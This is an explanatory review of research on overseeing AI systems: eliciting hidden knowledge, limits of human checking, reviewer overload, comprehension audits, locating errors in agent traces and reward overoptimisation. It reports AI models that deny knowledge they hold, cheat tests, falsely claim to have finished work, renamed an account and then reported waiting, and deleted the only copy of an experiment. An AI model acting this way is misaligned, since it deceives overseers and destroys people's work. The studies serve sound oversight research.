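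The theorem covers any training strategy that does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well by its own measure. Such a strategy may produce the system that simulates the evaluator, even if all the feedback during training was correct. Using better evaluators, or more of them, would not remove this possibility. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so training might still produce the honest system. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can reward honest answers under certain conditions. The theorem does not cover methods that examine a model's internals, because they use more than behaviour.

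In experiments on real models, researchers can tell whether they have extracted a model's knowledge only if they already have it themselves, so they plant the knowledge in the model first. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to help an auditor guess the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue.

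This may well fail on a model that conceals things more thoroughly. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built harder test cases, models that answer properly when the overseer seems to know the answer and withhold it otherwise. The strongest of these models retains the knowledge it hides and resists attempts to extract it much better than earlier test models did.

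Another approach trains models without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that such training matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant, which is encouraging where human labels are poor. But the paper also acknowledges the criticism that earlier unsupervised methods often fail to find a model's knowledge because so much else in the model is equally prominent.

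In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The field now seems closer to understanding the difficulty than to solving the problem. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, describes an agenda built on using a model's structure to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests. Detecting when an output looks good "for the wrong reasons" would catch the SmartVault's tampering, but according to the post, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

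### Is checking easier than doing?

Training from human feedback is promising largely because people can judge work that they couldn't do themselves. Jan Leike, who wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) with Krueger and colleagues, has long argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can guide systems more skilled than they are. For example, football fans who can't play can see which side is winning, and people who could never build a phone can tell a good one from a bad one.

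In an analogy from computer science, a solution can be easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of them cannot be solved quickly.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that checking is not easier in general. The analogy with NP can't show that it is, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even for these problems, the advantage is only guaranteed when a solution exists. A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a large puzzle has none. Many of the claims that matter about AI behaviour are also claims that something is absent, such as that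 a program has no security holes or that a contract contains no hidden theft.

| Task | What would settle the question | Which is easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of 8,051 | One multiplication | Checking |
| Fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the rest can still be completed | The full solution, if the author shows it | Checking, with the author's help |
| Write a program with no security holes | One hole proves it unsafe, but finding none proves little | Often doing, for a careful author of a simple program |
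| Output a random string | Nothing in the string itself | Doing |

The Sudoku row comes from Arbital. B may be able to solve the puzzle, but if it has many solutions, most won't fit the part A filled in. B's greater skill therefore doesn't help until A shows its solution.

So Leike's claim holds best where quality is visible on the surface or the author can prove it, while Wentworth's objection holds best where good work means work without hidden faults. The source of the work also matters, because a critic can usually assume that an honest author's work is original. The critic can't safely assume this about a trained system's work, since training favours whatever the critic fails to check.

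Checking work can also be too hard even when it is easier than doing the work. If checking takes a tenth of the effort, a project that would take a person 10,000 hours needs 1,000 hours of checking.

### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

Some tasks have no agreed standard to check work against. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's spectrum of tasks from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, while fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

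People can judge some things well without clear criteria. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Their main example is AI safety research, which developers increasingly hand over to AI agents. Someone must then decide whether all the evidence shows that the next model is safe to deploy.

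That decision requires two difficult judgements. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they test something else, such as honesty in staged situations, and must judge how far the results apply to real ones. They must also combine many findings that may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

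A hypothetical reviewer starts with even odds that a model is scheming or harmless, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the model is harmless. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of harmless, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are all sound or all unsound, they provide no more evidence than one paper, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or a 33% chance of scheming. A reviewer who read each paper carefully but treated them as independent could therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct within its own scope.

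Human researchers make errors like this too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will have more trouble with AI-made research:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
2. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
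3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share errors, so agreement between them means less than agreement between separate people.
4. Agents can produce far more research, which hurries the reviewers and makes it harder to trace how the findings depend on one another.
5. The argument that a very advanced system is safe may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

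The fifth reason is the most speculative because it concerns systems well beyond human ability. The paper argues for all five reasons but doesn't measure how much each contributes, and it acknowledges that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. False claims of success are unusually easy to catch when the task is known to be impossible.

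One objection is that science has always contained undetected errors and has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects itself in fields where hypotheses are easy to test. They think it does so less well in psychology, and they doubt that AI safety can rely on it, since researchers might discover an error only by deploying a dangerous model. Their argument depends on the first serious failure being very harmful. If failures arrive gradually and small ones come first, as they have so far, researchers will have more chances to correct themselves than Bowkis and colleagues allow.

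Experiments could test much of this. The paper suggests using tasks that specialists can judge and laypeople can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training cutoff. Experimenters would then know the right answer, but the evaluators would not.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a group of people has the knowledge needed to judge an answer, but no one person has all of it. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts.

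Multiple-choice questions might have K options, each in one specialist's field. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the option from their field is the answer. A yes gives the question an ordinary label, while a no rules out only that option.

Let a be the model's accuracy, and let p be how often the model picks the option that a specialist has ruled out. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out the same one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

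p = (1 − a) / (K − 1), which gives a = 1 − (K − 1)·p

If each question has four options, a model that picks the excluded option 8% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%, which can be calculated without anyone knowing the right answers.

The derivation assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, which is why the specialist must be chosen at random. Suppose a model is 60% accurate, so p should be about 13%. If specialists could choose what to reject, they might reject absurd options that the model picks only 2% of the time, and the formula would then give an accuracy of 94%.

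Ruling out one option also provides less information than naming the right one. To get an equally precise estimate of accuracy, developers need 1 + (K − 2)/a times as many labels, where K is the number of options and a is the accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks, using small OpenAI models and equal numbers of both kinds of label, 300 of each for most benchmarks and 120 for GPQA. These are the averages of three runs, in per cent:

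| Benchmark | Estimate from ruled-out options | Estimate from ordinary labels | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.0 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| MATH | 48.4 | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 80.4 | 84.9 | 83.9 |

Single runs using ruled-out options are less reliable than the averages suggest. On MMLU-Pro, estimates from ruled-out options had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the three runs, compared with 1.7 for ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out options gave an accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary labels, even though there were 15 times as many ruled-out labels.

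The researchers also used the estimate as a training signal. Two programs that automatically design AI workflows searched for designs that scored well on it, and the workflows they found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each program, the researchers tried both the raw rate of avoiding excluded options and the corrected estimate, and reported whichever did better, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

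Yin and colleagues generated the "not this one" labels from answers they already had, without involving any cardiologists or financial analysts, so the experiments confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably real specialists rule out answers. Specialists may be unsure, and their fields may overlap. Much of what AI systems do also isn't multiple choice, though some open-ended work can be put into that form. For example, when a large online service fails and nobody knows why, the engineers responsible for each component can often rule out their own.

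## When there is too much to review carefully

Even with the full record and all the knowledge they need, evaluators can misjudge work because they don't have time to examine it. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 records of AI agents at work. Agents operating a computer terminal took 33 steps on average, and the longest runs in the collection had 200. At 20 seconds a step, an evaluator would need 11 minutes to read an average terminal run and more than 18 hours to read a hundred of them.

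Evaluators in a hurry tend to judge by whatever is quickest to see, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose answer A is correct but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident. Evaluators who check the facts choose A, and the rest choose B. If 40% of them check, B wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores B ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than A. Training favours the wrong answer here whenever fewer than half of the evaluators check.

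### Confident and well-formatted answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provided early evidence that people respond to confidence. The researchers varied how assertive and complex generated answers were, then studied which answers people preferred and which errors they marked. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also skewed their marking of errors. Many kinds of error affected their overall preferences, but factual mistakes and inconsistencies had too little effect. The researchers also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes models more assertive.

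Formatting may work in a similar way, though there is little recent evidence on people. In a small test in *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, which could be chance in a sample this small. Four of the five AI graders chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for confident answers and for specific details, such as numbers and technical terms, among the biases to test for in AI graders. Developers who replace hurried people with AI graders may therefore give surface features more influence.

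### Defects that pass the tests

When an agent writes software, a passing test is often the most persuasive surface cue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functionality.

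Participants readily spotted the visible failures, which is unsurprising because the software pointed them out. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
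| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero. That test takes seconds to run, but the participant has to think of it. In 29 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant never tested any specific risk.

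In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings would have done little to help a developer decide which code to check again. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, at least when the researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's own average.

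Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful reviews (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore give the most careful reviewers a low score.

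After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. People made extra checks about as often as before, but chose more relevant ones and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Seeing a visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so the effect may not be real.

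The overall 39% figure depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so some failures probably came from a lack of knowledge as well as a lack of attention. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

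### Redesigning the trace

Better presentation might let reviewers find errors without reading everything. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web and runs code for a user. The user can read the agent's trace, a record containing the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots.

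Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

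The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain the ranking. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price, and a summary of the steps does not show that kind of mistake.

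For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built the checklist into the full trace. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or left it unknown, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four finished answers with the original trace and four with the new one, with a soft limit of five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick.

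They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements, with a correction for small samples. For instance, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new trace. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the effect was 0.67 before the correction and 0.65 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

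| | Original trace | New trace | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each trace. The new trace's small advantage came entirely from the correct answers, because people rejected two of them with the original trace and none with the new one. With the new trace, people also felt more confident about the 11 errors they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the highly visible green ticks may have contributed.

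These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The speed result compares 13 judgements with 13, and the confidence result compares 11 with 11. Only the confidence result has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. On ordinary assumptions, a researcher would need roughly 240 participants to detect an effect of 0.18 reliably. Participants could also use a browser without restriction, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the traces. The study therefore does not show that trace design makes no difference to accuracy. But both this study and that of Dissanayake and colleagues give reason to doubt that a reviewer's confidence is evidence of a sound review.

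### More code for the same reviewers

Much of what people at AI companies now review is code for building AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The companies' review records are private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI use, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

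In that time, the median amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell to 46% of its 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use.

Combining these figures gives only a rough estimate, because some are medians and others are overall averages. If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and receive 0.46 times as many comments per line, they receive about 1.3 times as many comments in total. If they receive 0.36 times as many per line, the total is about the same as before. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as they did in 2024, but on nearly three times as much code.

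Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to say, and automatic tools may now catch small faults that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change, which lowers the rate for very large changes. By the end of the period, they found traces of AI use in only 17% of changes. They treat this as a minimum, so the changes without traces probably include a lot of AI-written code. They say the decline suggests reduced attention.

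Statements from inside the companies support this. Bodkin and colleagues quote a prediction by Anthropic that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the model GPT‑6 Astra to read what another has produced. Both researchers were describing their own experience, which may not be typical of OpenAI.

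Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study its code, design and results. They then question the people responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

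Every important aspect of the design, the software and the research process must have at least one contributor who can show that they understand it thoroughly. The standard for experimental findings is somewhat lower, since nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. If the contributors fail, the company must pause every release that depends on their work until they meet the standard. After repeated failures, it would have to withdraw earlier releases.

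The auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a problem affects 25% of contributions (f = 25%), 17 audits have a 99% chance of revealing it. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number of audits for three months. With f = 5%, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The formula assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognised it half the time, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem at f = 25%.

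A fairly small number of random audits could show a company that its staff had widely lost track of their work, but could easily miss a few badly understood contributions. To catch those, auditors would have to choose some cases by warning signs, such as very short review times. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use both methods, with enough random audits to show whether understanding is declining over time.

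The proposal has one clear advantage over counting comments or approvals, because a reviewer can approve code without reading it but would struggle to answer an expert's follow-up questions about it. People may also check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

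Nobody has piloted the audits, however, so it is unknown how consistently auditors would grade or whether teams that pass produce fewer defects. Someone can also understand a piece of work and still misjudge it. A programmer could explain the design of the billing software in detail without having noticed that it ignores refunds. The audits would show whether somebody was in a position to judge the work, but a pass would not show that the work was sound.

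The proposal also faces practical objections, most of which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient, staff may cram before the meeting, and companies may weaken the rules to keep up with competitors. Bodkin and colleagues' answers include giving staff short notice, banning punishment of individuals, and passing laws that bind every company. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The auditors would need this access, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

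The audits would limit AI development to a pace that people can still follow, but would not increase the amount of work that people can review. Companies that consider AI review good enough will see little reason to accept this limit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so those who want to remove people from the review should have to prove that it is.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

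If reviewers can read only part of a long trace, it matters which part they read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the end would have seen the agent waiting, but not the renamed account or the misdirected question.

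In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. If the record of a run were 100 pages long, the error would appear around page 18 and the failure around page 85. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so reviewers often have something to find if they know where to look. Claude, an AI model, made these annotations, so they need more checking by people. The researchers excluded seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they judged that neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass.

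Human annotators marked the first mistake in the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected. On software tasks, steps were wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, so correcting the first mistake could prevent many later ones. But in 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who checked only that step would usually miss the failure.

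Some successful runs were also harmful. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, then completed its task and received full marks. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions of various kinds and report that a simple text search missed 77% of them.

An AI model could in principle read the whole trace and point the reviewer to the right step. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models on this task. The best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The best models came within three steps of it in about half of the runs, which might save a reviewer some reading, but in the other half they would have pointed the reviewer to the wrong part of the trace. The test did not include newer models such as GPT‑6 Astra.

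The models were better at recognising that a run had failed at all, but their warnings would have saved reviewers little work. The software part of the benchmark contained 306 failed runs and 294 correct ones. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 caught 82% of the failures, and 61% of its warnings were right. People would therefore have to review about 69% of the runs to see 82% of the failures, whereas a random 69% of the runs would include about 69% of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about a quarter of the runs and caught only 32% of the failures.

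Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. For a failed run, they based 70% of the reward on the share of correct steps Scout recognised multiplied by the share of mistakes it recognised. The other 30% was for a correct verdict on the run as a whole. A model that recognised 90% of the correct steps and 60% of the mistakes would get 0.54 for the product. Most steps are correct, and a model that approved every step would recognise 100% of the correct ones and 0% of the mistakes. Multiplying gives that model zero, while averaging would give it 0.5.

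They report that Scout locates mistakes better than the much larger models. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for single attempts to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, only 0.6 points (three tasks) higher than when the best larger model chose. None of these tests involved human reviewers, so they don't show that people would judge a run more accurately if Scout marked the suspicious step. The study of the redesigned trace suggests that such marks could also make people overconfident about the unmarked steps.

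### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers can also save time by reading some cases in full and accepting the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much review an agent needs. The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. An oversight policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The researchers chose the policy that required the least review while meeting a target for accuracy, then tested it on new cases.

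OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To raise accuracy to a target of 76%, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT‑5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases between two systems with almost the same accuracy, presumably because the policy could pick out Sonnet 5's errors more easily. Both review rates are high for a gain of a little over three points, perhaps partly because the policy had to meet the target with statistical confidence on the new cases. Other kinds of work could give quite different results.

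Choosing the right cases helps only if people review them properly. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, and people have time to review 30. A random 30 would contain six of the 20 errors on average, while 30 chosen well by risk might contain 15. The table shows the final accuracy if reviewers fix every error in the cases they review, and if they fix 39% of them, as participants did with the silent defects.

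| | Reviewers fix every error | Reviewers fix 39% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cases chosen at random | 86% | 82% |
| 30 cases chosen by risk | 95% | 86% |

An excellent selection of cases reviewed carelessly does no better than a random selection reviewed carefully. Skipping safe cases and using the time saved to read the risky ones more slowly improves both the selection and the review.

Using an agent's stated confidence to choose which cases to review has a further weakness when the same verdicts are used for training. If the agent earns more reward when its work escapes review, training will favour claiming high confidence, and its riskiest cases may go unread. Developers can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the cases accepted without review. If 10% of those are wrong, a sample of 35 has a 97% chance of including at least one error, though the reviewer still has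 to notice it.

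## How evaluators' mistakes pass into the trained system

How much harm an evaluator's mistake does to the trained system depends largely on whether it is random or follows a pattern.

### Random mistakes mostly cancel out

Suppose an evaluator would prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, but random slips reverse a fraction ε of the recorded choices. The record then shows a as the winner in two cases: the evaluator preferred a and made no slip, or preferred b and slipped. The probability of this is

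(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If an evaluator prefers answer a with probability p = 0.73 but records the opposite choice by mistake with probability ε = 0.2, a wins 63.8% of the recorded comparisons instead of 73%. These slips multiply a's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the preferred answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. At one half, the record contains no information about the evaluator's preferences, and above one half, the order reverses.

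If random mistakes reverse a fraction ε of evaluators' choices, and ε is 0.2, a gap of 1 between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks to 0.57. Training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly, and developers can compensate by collecting more data. They need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to tell which of two closely matched answers has the higher score. That is 2.8 times as many if ε is 0.2, and 25 times as many if it is 0.4.

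In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on preferences from a larger AI model. When they added noise that changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, the relationship between the amount of data and the results stayed much the same, though the fit was slightly looser. But this noise was mild, because it mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer makes little difference.

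### Systematic mistakes change what training rewards

The formula for random slips assumes that they have nothing to do with the content of the answers. Real evaluators miss some errors far more often than others. Consider two systems whose answers are either right or wrong, and evaluators who accept every right answer but catch only some of the wrong ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
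| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators catch | 60% | 20% |
| Approval (share of all answers accepted) | 82% | 92% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 15% | 35% |

Suppose evaluators approve every right answer but also some wrong ones. System A is right 70% of the time and gets 40% of its wrong answers approved, so its approval rate is 70 + 12 = 82%. System B is right 60% of the time and gets 80% of its wrong answers approved, so its approval rate is 60 + 32 = 92%. Training for approval therefore favours B, although B is wrong more often and about 35% of its approved answers are wrong, compared with about 15% of A's. If evaluators instead misjudged a random 20% of all answers, A would get 62% approval and B 56%, and training would favour A.

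The example also shows how the incentive changes as errors become harder to catch. If a is the share of right answers and f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, then

approval = a + f(1 − a)

Evaluators approve 40% of system A's wrong answers, so its f is 40%. Raising A's accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.6 points of approval, while raising f by one point adds 0.3. For system B, f is 80%, and the same changes add 0.2 and 0.4 points. So making errors harder to spot raises approval more than improving accuracy does for B, but not for A. Which change training produces also depends on how easy each is to learn.

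In the terms of Lang and colleagues, B shows deceptive inflation relative to A, because evaluators overestimate it more and approve of it more.

### Too much optimisation

A policy can go wrong even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, because the reward model only approximates the evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this approximation fails as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human evaluator with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller reward models.

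They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. To measure how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual output, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the true score closely followed

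best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. To see what the first formula implies, let α = 1 and β = 0.2, and suppose the reward model's own score rises as 1.2d. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues did find that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to d.

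| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

The true score peaks at around 1,400 answers. Beyond that, the reward model's score keeps rising while the chosen answer gets worse. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see no reason to stop adding answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

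They explain the curve with two kinds of error, which resemble random and systematic mistakes. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 1, both normally distributed. An answer that scores 5 points above average then has an expected quality only 4 points above average. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline.

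Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with the same setup, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

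Larger reward models and more data both improved the true score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Fresh feedback should also help, because it covers the kinds of answer the policy has started to produce. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd ln k to the final true score.

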